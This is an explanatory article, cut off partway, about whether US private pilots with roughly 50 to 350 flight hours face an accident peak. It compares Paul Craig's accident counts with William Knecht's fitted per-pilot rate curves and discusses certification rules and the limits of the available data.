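# The accident peak among private pilots with a few hundred flight hours

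## Pilot certificates, flight hours and ways to measure accident risk

Private pilots fly for their own purposes and may not charge for it. In the United States, their accidents seem to cluster after the early hours of training, when they have perhaps a few hundred hours of experience. In *The Killing Zone*, first published in 2001, the flight instructor Paul Craig (2026) called this period the "killing zone" and placed it between about 50 and 350 hours. Researchers have since disagreed about how wide the range is, and about whether it exists at all after adjusting for the number of pilots and how much they fly.

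Private flying is part of general aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates crashes, defines general aviation in its *Statistical Reviews* as all US civil flying except that of airlines and commuter and charter operators. Most of it takes place in small aircraft. It includes lessons, crop-dusting and weekend trips, and one person may do several of these within a few years.

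### From the first lesson to a few thousand hours

The total flight hours in a pilot's logbook are the usual stand-in for experience. The total starts with the first lesson, so it includes time with an instructor. The rules for each certificate are in *Part 61—Certification* of the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations.

A student pilot first flies with an instructor, who sits beside her at a second set of controls. Before she can fly alone, the instructor must teach her a list of skills, judge her competent and sign a 90-day endorsement for that model of aircraft. Craig describes the instructor's power as a veto, and says a good instructor lets the student gather the facts and decide whether to go before having the last word. Solo trips to distant airports need a further signature, and the instructor usually checks the planning for each one. A student is not allowed to carry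 passengers.

The private pilot certificate ends that supervision. An applicant must be at least 17 and, under the eCFR's *§ 61.109 Aeronautical experience*, must have logged at least 40 flight hours, including 20 with an instructor and 10 alone. Students at schools with a syllabus approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can apply with 35. Most people take much longer, and a commonly quoted average is about 65 hours. Applicants must also pass a written exam and then a practical test in the air, called the checkride.

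Once a student passes the private pilot test, she can carry passengers, fly at night and fly across the country without an instructor's permission. She may share the cost of a flight with her passengers but not take payment for it. An instructor has to review her flying every two years, and she needs three recent takeoffs and landings before she carries passengers. Otherwise, she decides for herself whether to fly. A typical student therefore stops needing an instructor's permission at about the number of flight hours where Craig's band begins.

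A private pilot without further training may not fly in cloud. She operates under visual flight rules (VFR), keeping the aircraft level and clear of the ground and other traffic by looking outside. In most controlled airspace at the heights small aircraft use, she needs at least three miles of visibility and must stay a set distance from any cloud. Weather below the visual minimums counts as instrument meteorological conditions (IMC). With no horizon in view, a pilot's inner ear cannot reliably distinguish a steady turn from level flight, so she has to trust the instruments over her own sense of balance. Training for the private certificate includes three hours of flying by instruments, which is enough in principle to turn round and get out of such conditions.

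The instrument rating qualifies a pilot to fly in cloud or poor visibility on purpose. It takes 40 hours of real or simulated instrument flying, 50 hours as pilot in command on cross-country flights, and another test. It is optional, and many private pilots never get it. Those who do must keep practising, or they lose the right to use it until they catch up. Investigators use the term "VFR into IMC" for a flight that starts out visually and continues into these conditions.

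At 250 hours (fewer at some approved schools), a pilot can take the test for a commercial certificate. The test is stricter, and the main legal change is that the pilot may now be paid to fly. Many people who want a flying career teach at this stage because it lets them build hours without paying for them. The certificate that airline captains hold normally requires 1,500 hours. By the time career pilots have a few thousand hours, they may do nearly all their flying for an airline, which is outside general aviation. They then appear in general aviation accident records only if they have an accident while flying off duty. Someone who flies 50 hours a year for pleasure needs 20 years to log the first 1,000 hours.

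Pilots' flight hours do not always correspond to their certificates. Craig describes a 2018 crash at Midland, Texas, in which the pilot had 192 hours but was still legally a student.

### What counts as an accident

The NTSB uses the legal definition of an aircraft accident in the eCFR's *§ 830.2 Definitions*. An accident is an occurrence, between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has got off, in which someone dies or is seriously injured or the aircraft is substantially damaged. It is a fatal accident if someone dies of their injuries within 30 days. Damage is "substantial", roughly, if it affects the aircraft's strength, performance or handling and would normally need a major repair. Bent landing gear alone does not count, nor does an engine failure that damages nothing else.

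The threshold matters for any argument about experience because accident records include only errors that ended badly enough to meet it. They omit the pilot who strays into cloud and comes out safely, and the one who runs out of fuel and glides to a clean landing in a field. The NTSB includes suicides and stolen aircraft in its accident counts but excludes them when it calculates rates.

### Three measures of risk

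Analysts can sort accidents into bands by the pilot's total flight hours. The simplest measure is the accident count, the number of accidents in a band. The accident rate per pilot is that count divided by the number of pilots in the band, usually over one year, which gives the average pilot's chance of an accident in that year. The accident rate per flight hour is the count divided by the hours those pilots flew, which is closer to the risk of the next hour in the air. A band with many pilots can have the highest count even if each pilot is fairly safe, and pilots who fly a great deal can have a high rate per pilot but a low rate per hour.

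Exposure is the amount of flying people do, and so the number of chances they have to crash. When it changes, the number of accidents and the accident rate can move in opposite directions, even for the country as a whole. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), a membership body with its own Air Safety Institute, has published yearly figures that show this in *Overall Accident Data*. Accidents fell from 1,224 in 2018 to 1,169 in 2019, but the rate rose from 4.56 to 4.88 per 100,000 hours because people flew less. Accidents rose from 1,051 in 2020 to 1,124 in 2021 as flying recovered from the pandemic, but the rate fell from 4.69 to 4.28.

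AOPA says in its annual accident review, *The Richard G. McSpadden Report*, that the accident rate per 100,000 flight hours is usually the most informative measure. That seems right for a whole country, but no one centrally records the hours that small aircraft fly. The FAA estimates them from an annual survey in which a sample of owners and operators report how much their aircraft flew and for what purpose. Because the survey covers aircraft rather than pilots, an analyst who wants the hours flown by pilots with 200 logged hours has to find them elsewhere or model them.

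### How dangerous it is now

The institute's 36th McSpadden Report came out in November 2026 and covers 2024, the latest year with complete data. According to AIN's *AOPA Air Safety Institute Reports Lower GA Accident Rates for 2024* (2026), there were 1,064 accidents that year, 164 of them fatal. The rates were 3.69 accidents and 0.57 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, down from 3.86 and 0.65 in 2023. By AOPA's figures, the fatal rate was 0.88 in 2019, so it fell by about a third in five years.

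The figure for non-commercial airplanes, which leaves out helicopters and most paid work, is the better comparison for private pilots. That rate was 0.64 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, or roughly one in 156,000 hours. Someone who flew 100 hours a year at that average risk would have about a 1 in 1,600 chance of a fatal accident each year.

Other organizations report higher rates for roughly the same period. The FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) estimates 0.68 for fiscal year 2024, and the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* gives 0.721 for the calendar year. The FAA's and AOPA's rates imply almost the same number of flight hours, between 28 and 29 million, but the FAA counts 195 fatal accidents and AOPA counts 164. Some of that difference must come from scope, because AOPA leaves out gliders, balloons and airplanes above 12,500 pounds, though it includes charter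 flights, which the NTSB does not class as general aviation. A difference of about 0.1 between two published rates may therefore not reflect any difference in safety.

The purpose of the flight makes a far larger difference. The published 2024 totals do not separate personal flying from instruction, but AOPA found that in 2010 personal flights in airplanes had more than three times as many accidents per hour as instructional flights and six times as many fatal ones. Liberty University's *School of Aeronautics teams with AOPA Air Safety Institute* (2024) reports that the fatal accident rate in training fell from an average of 0.49 per 100,000 hours in 2000–2004 to 0.26 in 2015–2019. AOPA put the 2019 rate for all non-commercial airplanes at 1.02, about four times as high, though the two samples cover slightly different aircraft.

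Part of this gap comes from how the NTSB classifies flights. AOPA's *What's in a name?* found that the agency had classed more than a quarter of accidents on student solos as "personal" flights. Some of the students had flown against their instructors' orders, and a few were not alone, but AOPA staff still found 275 accidents over ten years that belonged under instruction. Adding these raised the official instructional total by 16 percent, and the staff expected to add another 40 to 60 from flights with an instructor aboard. A correction of about a fifth would shrink a threefold gap to about two and a half times. The gap is real, but studies that use the NTSB's labels uncorrected will make student flying look somewhat safer than it is and personal flying somewhat more dangerous.

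### The chance that an accident kills

The fatal accident rate is the accident rate multiplied by the share of accidents that are fatal. In 2024 about 15.4 percent of general aviation accidents were fatal, so an accident rate of 3.69 gave a fatal accident rate of 0.57. The fatal accident rate can therefore rise because pilots crash more often or because a larger share of their crashes are fatal.

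The kind of accident largely decides which crashes people survive. The figures that AIN gives for non-commercial airplanes in 2024 work out as follows.

| Type of accident | Accidents | Fatal | Share fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 332 | 5 | 1.5% |
| Fuel management | 106 | 10 | 9% |
| Takeoff and climb | 202 | 36 | 18% |
| Weather | 23 | 14 | 61% |
| All non-commercial airplane accidents | 902 | 139 | 15% |

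Landing accidents are the most common type and among the least deadly. Weather accidents are rare, but most are fatal. Accidents in which a pilot flying under visual rules enters instrument conditions (VFR into IMC) are fatal even more often. AOPA's yearly summaries for non-commercial airplanes list 62 such accidents from 2019 to 2023, of which 58 were fatal.

Craig found 661 accidents to students flying solo in the records for 2012 to 2021, of which 41, or 6.2 percent, were fatal. Among private pilots the share was 14.3 percent. Most of the student accidents happened on takeoff or landing, and the NTSB most often attributed them to a hard landing or "abnormal contact with the runway". These percentages don't show which group crashes more often, because they cover only pilots who had accidents. But if beginners mostly damage aircraft on the runway and pilots with 200 hours are more likely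 to fly into cloud, a chart of fatal accidents by flight hours will peak later than a chart of all accidents, even if both groups crash equally often.

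## Craig's finding: accident counts peak between 50 and 350 hours

Craig sorts NTSB accident reports by the pilot's total flight hours and counts the accidents in each block of hours. The counts start low, climb steeply once pilots pass about 50 hours, and then decline, with a tail that extends into the thousands of hours. He has done this for three editions, using accidents from 1983 to 2023. The peak range has stayed at 50 to 350 hours, but the kind of accident he counts has changed.

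### Three editions, one range

Craig wrote the first edition in 2000, using accidents from 1983, the year he became a flight instructor, to 1999. The second edition came out in 2013 and used data up to 2011 to see whether the training initiatives of the 2000s had changed the pattern. Both focused on fatal accidents. The third covers 2012 to 2023 and, according to General Aviation News in *The Killing Zone Updated* (2026), includes accidents of every severity. In episode 123 of Sporty's *Pilot's Discretion Podcast*, Craig said there were 12,406 of these accidents and that the pilot was unhurt in 72 percent of them.

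The change of accident type should have moved the peak to fewer hours, since student accidents are seldom fatal. But the band is 300 hours wide, so the peak could have moved within it without changing its edges. The agreement between the editions is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

The publisher advertised the first edition of *The Killing Zone* with a range of 40 to 250 hours, and booksellers' pages still carry that figure, but the range in the book has most likely been 50 to 350 from the start. William Knecht, a researcher at the FAA's Civil Aerospace Medical Institute, took the first edition's range as about 50 to 350 hours in *Predicting General Aviation Accident Frequency From Pilot Total Flight Hours* (2012), which appeared before the second edition. The second edition's blurb, reproduced on Aircraft Spruce's page *The Killing Zone Second Edition*, also gives 50 to 350.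 The 40 to 250 figure looks like a publisher's variant.

A bigger ambiguity is whether the range describes the number of accidents or each pilot's risk. Sporty's introduces the episode by saying that pilots with 50 to 350 hours are involved in more fatal accidents than anyone else, which is a claim about counts. The publisher of the third edition advertises it by saying that pilots are "at the greatest risk" in that band, which is a claim about individual risk. Craig has used both meanings. In 2017 he thanked readers for pointing out that the frequency of accidents and the rate of accidents "are not interchangeable", and said he believed he had explained this better in the second edition. In the Sporty's interview he nevertheless described the zone as the one with "the higher accident rates".

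### Craig's explanation

*Predicting Accident Rates From General Aviation Pilot Total Flight Hours* (Knecht, 2015) summarises Craig's 2001 argument that pilots in the band are overconfident because they think they have mastered the aircraft, and that they lack experience of rare and difficult events. In the third edition's chapter on types of pilot, Craig emphasises supervision. He notes that student pilots have fewer accidents than private pilots who have passed an FAA test, and writes, "I believe that the flight instructor oversight is making this difference."

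Craig thinks new pilots flying without an instructor for the first time account for much of the rise in accidents at 50 hours, but he does not estimate how much. They cannot account for all of it, because some pilots have already left their instructors by then. Most students are still training at 50 hours, but the sport and recreational certificates, which allow more limited flying, require only 20 and 30 hours.

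The same chapter has a chart of accidents to private pilots alone, in 50-hour blocks up to 1,000 hours. Craig explains that the first block is low because few people become private pilots with under 50 hours. He says the later blocks are lower because there are fewer private pilots at those levels, and from 250 hours some of them move on to commercial certificates. The number of pilots in each block would therefore produce a hump even if every private pilot had the same risk.

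### One accident per 243 students, one per 46 private pilots

Craig divides accidents by the number of pilots once in the chapter, to compare students with private pilots. From 2012 to 2021, students flying solo had 661 accidents, and there were 160,797 active student pilots in an average year, which Craig works out to one accident for every 243 students. Private pilots with up to 1,000 hours had 3,588 accidents, 514 of them fatal, and there were 166,001 private pilots in an average year, or one accident for every 46 pilots. He calls this a "raw numbers comparison", and it needs several corrections.

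The 1 in 46 figure divides ten years of accidents by the number of private pilots in one average year, so it is ten times too high as a yearly chance of an accident. The yearly figures are about 1 in 460 for private pilots and 1 in 2,430 for students. The same error affects both groups, so the accident rate for private pilots is still about 5.3 times the rate for students.

The private figure also leaves out accidents to private pilots with more than 1,000 hours, although those pilots are in the 166,001. Including their accidents would raise the private rate and widen the gap.

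Other corrections would lower the ratio. The student accidents are solo accidents only, but the 160,797 students include people who have not yet flown alone. They may also include many who have given up, because student certificates issued since 2016 do not expire. If only half of these students flew solo in a given year, the ratio would drop from 5.3 to 2.6.

The gap in accidents may also reflect how much each group flies. Suppose a typical student flies 10 solo hours in a year, the minimum for the private test, and a typical private pilot flies 50. That fivefold difference in hours would account for nearly all of the 5.3-fold gap in accidents. These figures are only an illustration, but nothing in Craig's comparison rules them out.

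The gap in fatal accidents is harder to explain by flying time alone. Over the decade there were 41 among solo students and 514 among private pilots, or one per 3,900 students and one per 320 private pilots, a ratio of about 12. Even if private pilots flew five times as much as students, they would still have more than twice as many fatal accidents per hour. The industry has long held that instruction is among the safest kinds of general aviation, but AOPA's *How Safe is Flight Training?* similarly cautions that how well the numbers support this depends on which aspect of safety one looks at.

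The comparison groups people by certificate, so even a perfect version could not identify the range of hours in which accidents peak. A private pilot with 60 hours and one with 950 are in the same group. The students in Craig's accident records include people with 236, 500 and even 905 hours, many of them flying aircraft they owned. The comparison supports the idea that risk rises when supervision ends, but it cannot show whether risk falls again at 350 hours.

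### Knecht's study of the counts

In a 2012 report, Knecht asked a narrower question, whether a smooth curve can describe the number of accidents at each level of experience. He split NTSB records from 1983 to May 2011 into eight sets, by period, by whether the worst injury was serious or fatal, and by whether the pilot had an instrument rating. He then counted the pilots in each 100-hour bin and fitted several standard curves to each set.

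The fitting software could not handle raw flight hours because a few pilots had tens of thousands of them, many from airline or other paid flying. Taking the natural logarithm of the hours reduced the spread of these extreme values. Gamma, log-normal and Weibull curves then fitted about equally well, accounting for between 86 and 99 percent of the variation in the counts. Knecht preferred the gamma curve for practical reasons, mainly because he could put a confidence band around it. He made no claim about causes, partly because each type of curve suggests a different underlying process and all three fitted the data about equally well.

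Knecht's median for fatal accidents in 1983–2000 was 340 hours for pilots without an instrument rating, so half of them had fewer hours than that. For pilots with the rating it was about 1,135. The peak lies well below the median when a distribution has a long tail to the right, and it can be calculated from Knecht's published parameters.

His fitted count at *x* total hours is

count(*x*) = *A* × g(ln *x* − *δ*)

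where g is the gamma density with shape *α* and scale *β*, *δ* shifts the curve along the axis, and *A* sets its height. A gamma density with *α* above 1 is highest at (*α* − 1) × *β*. The count is therefore highest where ln *x* = *δ* + (*α* − 1) × *β*, and taking the exponential turns that back into hours.

For fatal accidents to pilots without an instrument rating in 1983–2000, *α* is 7.789, *β* is 0.286 and *δ* is 2.821:

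2.821 + (7.789 − 1) × 0.286 = 4.763, and e^4.763 ≈ 117 hours

For pilots with the rating, *α* is 4.902, *β* is 0.311 and *δ* is 5.011:

5.011 + (4.902 − 1) × 0.311 = 6.225, and e^6.225 ≈ 505 hours

The same step gives a peak for each of the eight sets. The medians below are Knecht's, and the peaks follow from his parameters.

| Period and worst injury | Instrument rating | Pilots | Median hours | Peak of fitted count (hours) |
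|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–2000, fatal | No | 1,823 | 340 | 117 |
| 1983–2000, serious | No | 1,051 | 312 | 117 |
| 2001–2011, fatal | No | 571 | 421 | 129 |
| 2001–2011, serious | No | 328 | 455 | 153 |
| 1983–2000, fatal | Yes | 831 | 1,135 | 505 |
| 1983–2000, serious | Yes | 362 | 1,067 | 543 |
| 2001–2011, fatal | Yes | 465 | 1,241 | 483 |
| 2001–2011, serious | Yes | 164 | 1,010 | 318 |

All four peaks for pilots without an instrument rating fall inside Craig's band, toward its lower end. Three of the four peaks for instrument-rated pilots fall outside it, and the fourth comes from the smallest set, only 164 pilots. The peaks are approximate, because bins 100 hours wide cannot distinguish 117 hours from 130. Knecht also warns that the low end of these curves is unstable, since quite different parameters can fit almost equally well. In the first row, though, the choice of curve makes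 little difference, since his log-normal and Weibull fits peak at about 119 and 105 hours.

Integrating the fitted curves gives the share of fatal accidents in 1983–2000 that occurred between 50 and 350 hours. It is about half for pilots without an instrument rating, only about 5 percent for pilots with one, and a little over a third for the two groups together. Some of the difference arises because pilots need time to earn the rating, so there are no instrument-rated pilots at 60 hours to have accidents. The fitted curve for instrument-rated pilots begins at about 150 hours.

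The samples may be incomplete. The 1983–2000 sets contain 2,654 pilots in fatal accidents, about 147 a year. That is fewer than the 164 fatal accidents AOPA counted for 2024, even though Craig says accidents have declined over the years he has studied. Knecht describes his data as all pilots involved in general aviation accidents in each period, but his database query may have dropped records that lacked the pilot's hours or rating. If it did, and the missing pilots differed in experience from the rest, the curves would be somewhat inaccurate.

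Knecht also counted every pilot aboard, including some who were passengers and had no part in causing the accident. This probably matters less, because he estimates that about 90 percent of general aviation accidents involve a single pilot.

He concluded that the killing zone "may be wider than originally believed". The medians support that if the zone means the range of flight hours in which accidents happen, since in six of the eight sets more than half of the pilots had over 350 hours. But accidents may be spread over a wide range only because pilots' flight hours vary widely. The median for fatal accidents among pilots without an instrument rating rose from 340 hours in the first period to 421 in the second, which could have happened without any change in risk if the average private pilot had logged more hours by then.

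Accident counts are still the right measure for some purposes. Knecht suggests using his curves to allocate resources for pilot training. An agency that can fund only one safety course would want to know that half of the fatal accidents to pilots without an instrument rating happen before 340 hours, whether because those pilots are more reckless or because there are more of them.

### What a peak in counts can show about risk

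A pilot who goes from 100 to 150 hours flies exactly 50 hours on the way, whether it takes a summer or three years. If the pilot population is steady, the number of accidents in a 50-hour block is therefore

pilots who pass through the block × 50 × accidents per flight hour

Every pilot starts at zero hours and passes through each block of hours in order, so the number of pilots passing through can't increase from one block to the next. A larger number of pilots therefore can't explain the rise in accident counts before the peak, but a smaller number could help explain the fall after it.

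On the rising side of the peak, accidents go up while the number of pilots passing through stays level or goes down, so accidents per hour must be rising. A contributor to *Private pilot dropout hours*, a thread on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, reached the same conclusion. He assumed that experience had no effect on safety and worked out how pilots would have to come and go to produce the counts in Craig's book. Only 40 percent of them could start at zero hours. Another 40 percent would have to appear at 50 hours without having flown the first 50, and the last 20 percent would have to appear between 100 and 150. He took this to mean that training is a "safety zone". The calculation comes from an anonymous forum post, but the logic is sound.

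The argument shows that the hours after about 50 are riskier than the hours before, most of which students fly under supervision. Part of that difference may be due to record-keeping, if reports of accidents during lessons list the instructor's hours instead of the student's. The argument also requires a chart of all pilots, so it fails for Craig's chart of private pilots, who appear on it only once they pass the test.

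Accident counts may fall after the peak because flying gets safer with experience or because pilots give up flying. Craig's upper limit of 350 hours depends entirely on this decline. The forum contributor thought there "might well be" a risky period of another 250 hours or so after training, but his conclusion depends on the dropout rate, which he had to guess.

Accident reports alone cannot show whether pilots in this range are at greater risk, because they include only pilots who had accidents. Knecht later compared instrument-rated pilots who had accidents with those who had none, and found that the two groups were distributed similarly across the flight-hour bands (correlation 0.845).

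## Accidents per pilot: Knecht's broader and later peak

Knecht sorted 832 instrument-rated pilots who had had serious or fatal accidents into bins of 100 flight hours, then did the same for instrument-rated pilots with no accident. Both charts had a hump at low hours and a long tail, and the counts in their bins had a correlation of 0.845. The number of accident-free pilots in a bin therefore accounts for roughly 71 percent (0.845 squared) of the variation in accident counts between bins. Knecht stopped trusting accident counts because he concluded that most of the "killing zone" in them could arise from fewer pilots reaching higher hours.

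The 71 percent is a share of the variation between bins, not of the accidents, and it weakens Craig's case less than it seems to. Two charts that both have a hump at low hours and a nearly empty tail will correlate strongly even if risk varies greatly with experience. Knecht's results for these instrument-rated pilots, described below, put the yearly accident rate about five times higher at 830 hours than at 250. The correlation is a good reason to distrust counts, but it does not show that risk is the same at all experience levels.

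### From counts to rates

Knecht's remedy was to divide. For each 100-hour bin he calculated

rate = pilots with accidents / (pilots with accidents + pilots without)

If Craig's hump only reflected the large number of low-hour pilots, it would disappear from a chart of these rates. Knecht examined this question in a 2013 journal article, *The “killing zone” revisited*, and in a technical report that the FAA published in 2015.

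The data came from a project with a different purpose. In *Effects of Training School Type and Examiner Type on General Aviation Flight Safety*, Knecht and Smith (2013) examined whether the type of flight school or examiner a pilot had affected her later safety record. They found no difference between types of school. One type of examiner seemed to produce safer pilots, but only 22 accident pilots had been tested by that type, and Knecht and Smith gave the result little weight.

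Their files covered 67,687 pilots, of whom 1,868 had a serious or fatal accident between January 2003 and August 2007. Of the accident pilots, 1,036 had no instrument rating and 832 had one.

Knecht and Smith counted only the pilot in command, the person with final authority over the flight, and assumed this was the instructor if one was aboard. This removes most of the passengers who had distorted Knecht's earlier fits to accident counts. They also left out students and anyone with fewer than 45 hours, so the data begin at about the point where an instructor's supervision ends.

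The accidents occurred over 4.65 years, but the data on accident-free pilots come from a single point in time. Knecht therefore divided each bin's rate by 4.65 to get an average yearly rate.

The rates were very noisy at high hours. A bin there may hold only one or two pilots, so a single accident produces a high rate next to a bin with a rate of zero. Knecht tried wider bins, but the accidents bunched together in neighbouring bins and the noise remained. Dropping outliers lost useful information, and a moving average blurred the hump. He finally weighted each bin by its statistical reliability, so that a bin with thousands of pilots influenced the curve far more than a bin with two.

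### The formula

Knecht fitted one curve to pilots without an instrument rating and another to pilots with one. The curve is the one he had used for accident counts with a base rate added:

rate(*x*) = *b* + *A* × g(ln *x* − *δ*)

As before, *x* is total flight hours and g is the gamma density, which in full is

g(*u*) = *u*^(*α*−1) × e^(−*u*/*β*) / (*β*^*α* × Γ(*α*))

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The base rate *b* reflects Knecht's view that every flight carries some risk, however experienced the pilot.

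| Parameter | What it does | No instrument rating | Instrument rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | Sets the yearly risk that remains at any experience | 0.0025 | 0.0011 |
| *A* | Stretches the hump up or down | 0.0130 | 0.0174 |
| *α* | Sets the hump's shape | 64.38 | 51.35 |
| *β* | Sets the hump's spread | 0.0924 | 0.0890 |
| *δ* | Shifts the hump left or right | 0.3648 | 2.243 |
| Weighted R² | Measures the fit (1 is perfect) | 0.654 | 0.775 |

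The R² values mean that the curves account for about 65 and 78 percent of the weighted variation in the bin rates. Knecht calls these values moderately good, and surprisingly high for such noisy data. He attributes them to the weighting, which gives most of the influence to the low-hour bins, where most of the pilots are. A high R² is therefore weak evidence that the curve is accurate at 1,000 or 2,000 hours.

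### Working the curve for pilots without the rating

At 250 hours, the gamma density with the parameters for unrated pilots is about 0.331. The yearly rate is then

0.0025 + 0.0130 × 0.331 = 0.0068

or 0.68 percent, about 1 in 150. Knecht gives the same answer for 250.5 hours, the median in this group. At 500 hours the density is about 0.542 and the rate is 0.0095, or about 1 in 105.

The top of the hump follows from the same rule as for the accident counts, because adding a constant does not move a peak sideways:

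No rating: 0.3648 + 63.38 × 0.0924 = 6.221, and e^6.221 ≈ 503 hours

Rating: 2.243 + 50.35 × 0.0890 = 6.724, and e^6.724 ≈ 832 hours

Knecht published the parameters and the single worked value. The two peaks and the other rates are calculations from his parameters, rounded:

| Total flight hours | Yearly rate, no instrument rating | Yearly rate, instrument rating |
|---|---|---|
| 78 | 0.26% | – |
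| 250 | 0.68% | 0.23% |
| 500 | 0.95% | 0.88% |
| 1,000 | 0.72% | 1.16% |
| 2,000 | 0.40% | 0.58% |

In this model, an unrated pilot's annual accident risk climbs throughout Craig's band, from about 0.25 percent at 50 hours to 0.87 percent at 350, and peaks at about 500 hours. It stays above twice the base rate from about 190 hours to about 1,550. A pilot with 1,000 hours has a slightly higher risk than one with 250 and about three times the risk of one with 78.

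The mismatch with Craig's range is worse for instrument-rated pilots. Their fitted accident rate is low at 250 hours and reaches its peak of 1.21 percent at more than twice his upper limit.

The loss of an instructor's supervision, which is Craig's explanation, doesn't fully explain the rise in Knecht's curves. Knecht's sample leaves out students, yet the rate among unrated pilots still more than doubles between 78 and 250 hours. The end of supervision may well cause a jump at the start, but it doesn't explain why a pilot who has been flying on her own for a hundred hours should be at more risk than one who has just begun.

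Knecht concludes that a killing zone "indeed exists" but may be far broader than Craig thought, with relatively high risk continuing well past 2,000 hours. The curve for rated pilots fits that description, since their rate at 2,000 hours is still about five times their base rate. For unrated pilots, the rate is only about 1.6 times the base rate by then, so "well past 2,000 hours" exaggerates how long their risk stays high.

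Knecht also describes a way to estimate one pilot's risk over a period if her total hours are recorded at its start and end. The method divides the fitted rate by 100 to get a risk for each hour flown, multiplies together the probabilities of flying each hour without an accident, and converts the result to a yearly risk. In his example, an instrument-rated pilot goes from 347 to 633 hours in 861 days, and her estimated yearly risk is about 1 percent. Dividing by 100 works only for someone who flies 100 hours a year, because his data contain accidents per pilot, not accidents per hour.

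### How firm the later peak is

Knecht trusts the curve for unrated pilots only between about 45 and 250 hours, a range that includes about half of them. For rated pilots, he trusts the curve only between about 45 and 500 hours, which includes roughly 30 percent of them. Both curves peak above these ranges, where the 95 percent confidence bands widen quickly, and he calls his conclusions tentative.

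A gamma density with *α* above 1 always rises to a single peak and then declines, so the fit will have a peak even if the reliable data show only a rise. In that case, the position of the peak depends heavily on the noisy bins and on the choice of formula.

Knecht and Smith had earlier fitted a curve to the same accidents, because raw flight hours had not worked in their statistical model. The model assumed that risk either rose steadily or fell steadily with hours, but in their data it was highest in the middle. Their curve had no base rate and used a simpler weighting. It peaked near 865 hours for unrated pilots and near 1,040 for rated ones. Dividing its rates by 4.65 makes them comparable with Knecht's later yearly rates.

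| Total flight hours | No rating, earlier fit | No rating, 2015 fit | Rating, earlier fit | Rating, 2015 fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.68% | 0.68% | 0.21% | 0.23% |
| 500 | 0.92% | 0.95% | 0.78% | 0.88% |
| 1,000 | 0.98% | 0.72% | 1.19% | 1.16% |
| 2,000 | 0.86% | 0.40% | 0.89% | 0.58% |

The two fits for unrated pilots agree at 250 hours and nearly agree at 500, but by 2,000 hours one rate is more than double the other. In both fits, the yearly rate rises between 78 and 250 hours, and it is probably higher still at 500. Where the rate peaks and how fast it then falls are much less certain. Knecht's figures therefore undermine Craig's upper limit of 350 hours but do not establish a new one.

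### Who was in the sample

The 67,687 pilots were just over a tenth of those licensed in the United States. Knecht and Smith began with 7,342 pilots in serious or fatal accidents and could use 1,868 of them, about a quarter. The NTSB and the FAA kept separate databases with no common identifier for pilots. The FAA had also stopped using Social Security numbers as certificate numbers in 2002, so a pilot could have one number in the accident file and another in the FAA's. The records of schools and examiners went back only to 1995, so the study left out everyone who had qualified earlier.

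The sample includes a quarter of the accident pilots but only a tenth of all pilots, and its average yearly accident rate is more than twice what the national totals would give. Pilots who qualified after 1995 may really have had more accidents, or the matching may have lost more of the accident-free pilots. The percentages in the tables could therefore all be too high. This would not shift the peak if the losses were unrelated to flight hours, but some probably were related.

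One reason is that the two groups' hours come from different sources. Accident pilots' hours are their totals at the time of the crash, while the other pilots' hours are those they reported at their latest medical examination, often as an estimate. Some pilots reported fewer hours than they had reported at their previous examination.

Private pilots under 40 needed a medical only every five years, and older ones every two. A pilot under 40 flying 50 hours a year could therefore have up to 250 hours more than her recorded total, a gap most of the width of Craig's band. A pilot whose latest medical dated from her first lessons would have had fewer than 45 hours on file, so Knecht and Smith would have dropped her as a presumed student, even if she had since reached 200. These errors could move the peak in either direction.

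The instrument ratings have a similar problem. An accident pilot counts as rated only if she held the right rating when she crashed, but an accident-free pilot counts as rated if she held one when the FAA drew the sample. Some of the accident-free pilots counted as rated had flown without the rating for part of the period.

The 1995 cutoff affects the high end of the curves more. A pilot who qualified in 1995 had at most about twelve and a half years before the data end in 2007, and had to fly about 80 hours a year to reach 1,000 hours in that time. The 1,000-hour pilots in the sample are therefore people who flew a lot, some of them probably for a living. The sample doesn't include hobby pilots who fly 50 hours a year and take 20 years to reach 1,000 hours, so it can't be used to test whether they have a higher risk than 250-hour pilots.

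Knecht and Smith assumed that their 65,819 comparison pilots already included the 1,868 who had accidents, and subtracted them. In 2015 Knecht instead added the two numbers. If the earlier assumption was right, he counted the accident pilots twice, which would lower the fitted rate for unrated pilots by about 4 percent of its value at the peak and by less elsewhere, too little to change the argument.

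### Since 2015

No one appears to have repeated Knecht's analysis with newer accidents. He asked the FAA and the NTSB to share a pilot identifier so that researchers could build larger samples.

The nearest thing to a later review is *Risk by experience*, an unsigned analysis on a website about general aviation crashes. It accepts Knecht's conclusion that the period of high risk is real but much longer than Craig claimed, and argues that no one can settle the matter without public data on the hours flown at each level of experience. It also wrongly says that Knecht modelled how much pilots at each level fly. He counted pilots and did not account for how many hours each of them flew in a year.

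The website's accident counts are more useful than its commentary. They cover 3,001 fatal accidents in fixed-wing general aviation aircraft since 2008 for which the pilot's hours are on record. The bands differ in width, so the fair comparison is the number of accidents per 100 hours of logbook experience:

| Total flight hours | Fatal accidents | Per 100 hours of experience |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 77 | 154 |
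| 50–100 | 77 | 154 |
| 100–150 | 102 | 204 |
| 150–250 | 195 | 195 |
| 250–350 | 193 | 193 |
| 350–500 | 204 | 136 |
| 500–1,000 | 509 | 102 |
| 1,000–2,000 | 554 | 55 |
| 2,000–5,000 | 538 | 18 |

The counts still have roughly the shape Craig described, with a plateau from 100 to 350 hours and a steady decline after that. But only 567 of the accidents, about 19 percent, involved pilots with 50 to 350 hours, and more than half involved pilots with over 1,000 hours.

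These newer counts can't confirm or refute Knecht's peak near 500 hours. The accident count per 100-hour span of experience falls by about half between 250 hours and the 500–1,000 band, but the yearly rate per pilot could still be higher in the later band if the number of pilots per 100-hour span falls by more than half. Checking this would require a current count of pilots by total hours, and Knecht had to assemble his from FAA certificate records and medical forms.

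## Accidents per hour flown

Knecht's yearly accident rate depends on how risky each hour of flying is and on how many hours pilots fly in a year:

accidents per pilot per year = accidents per flight hour × flight hours per pilot per year

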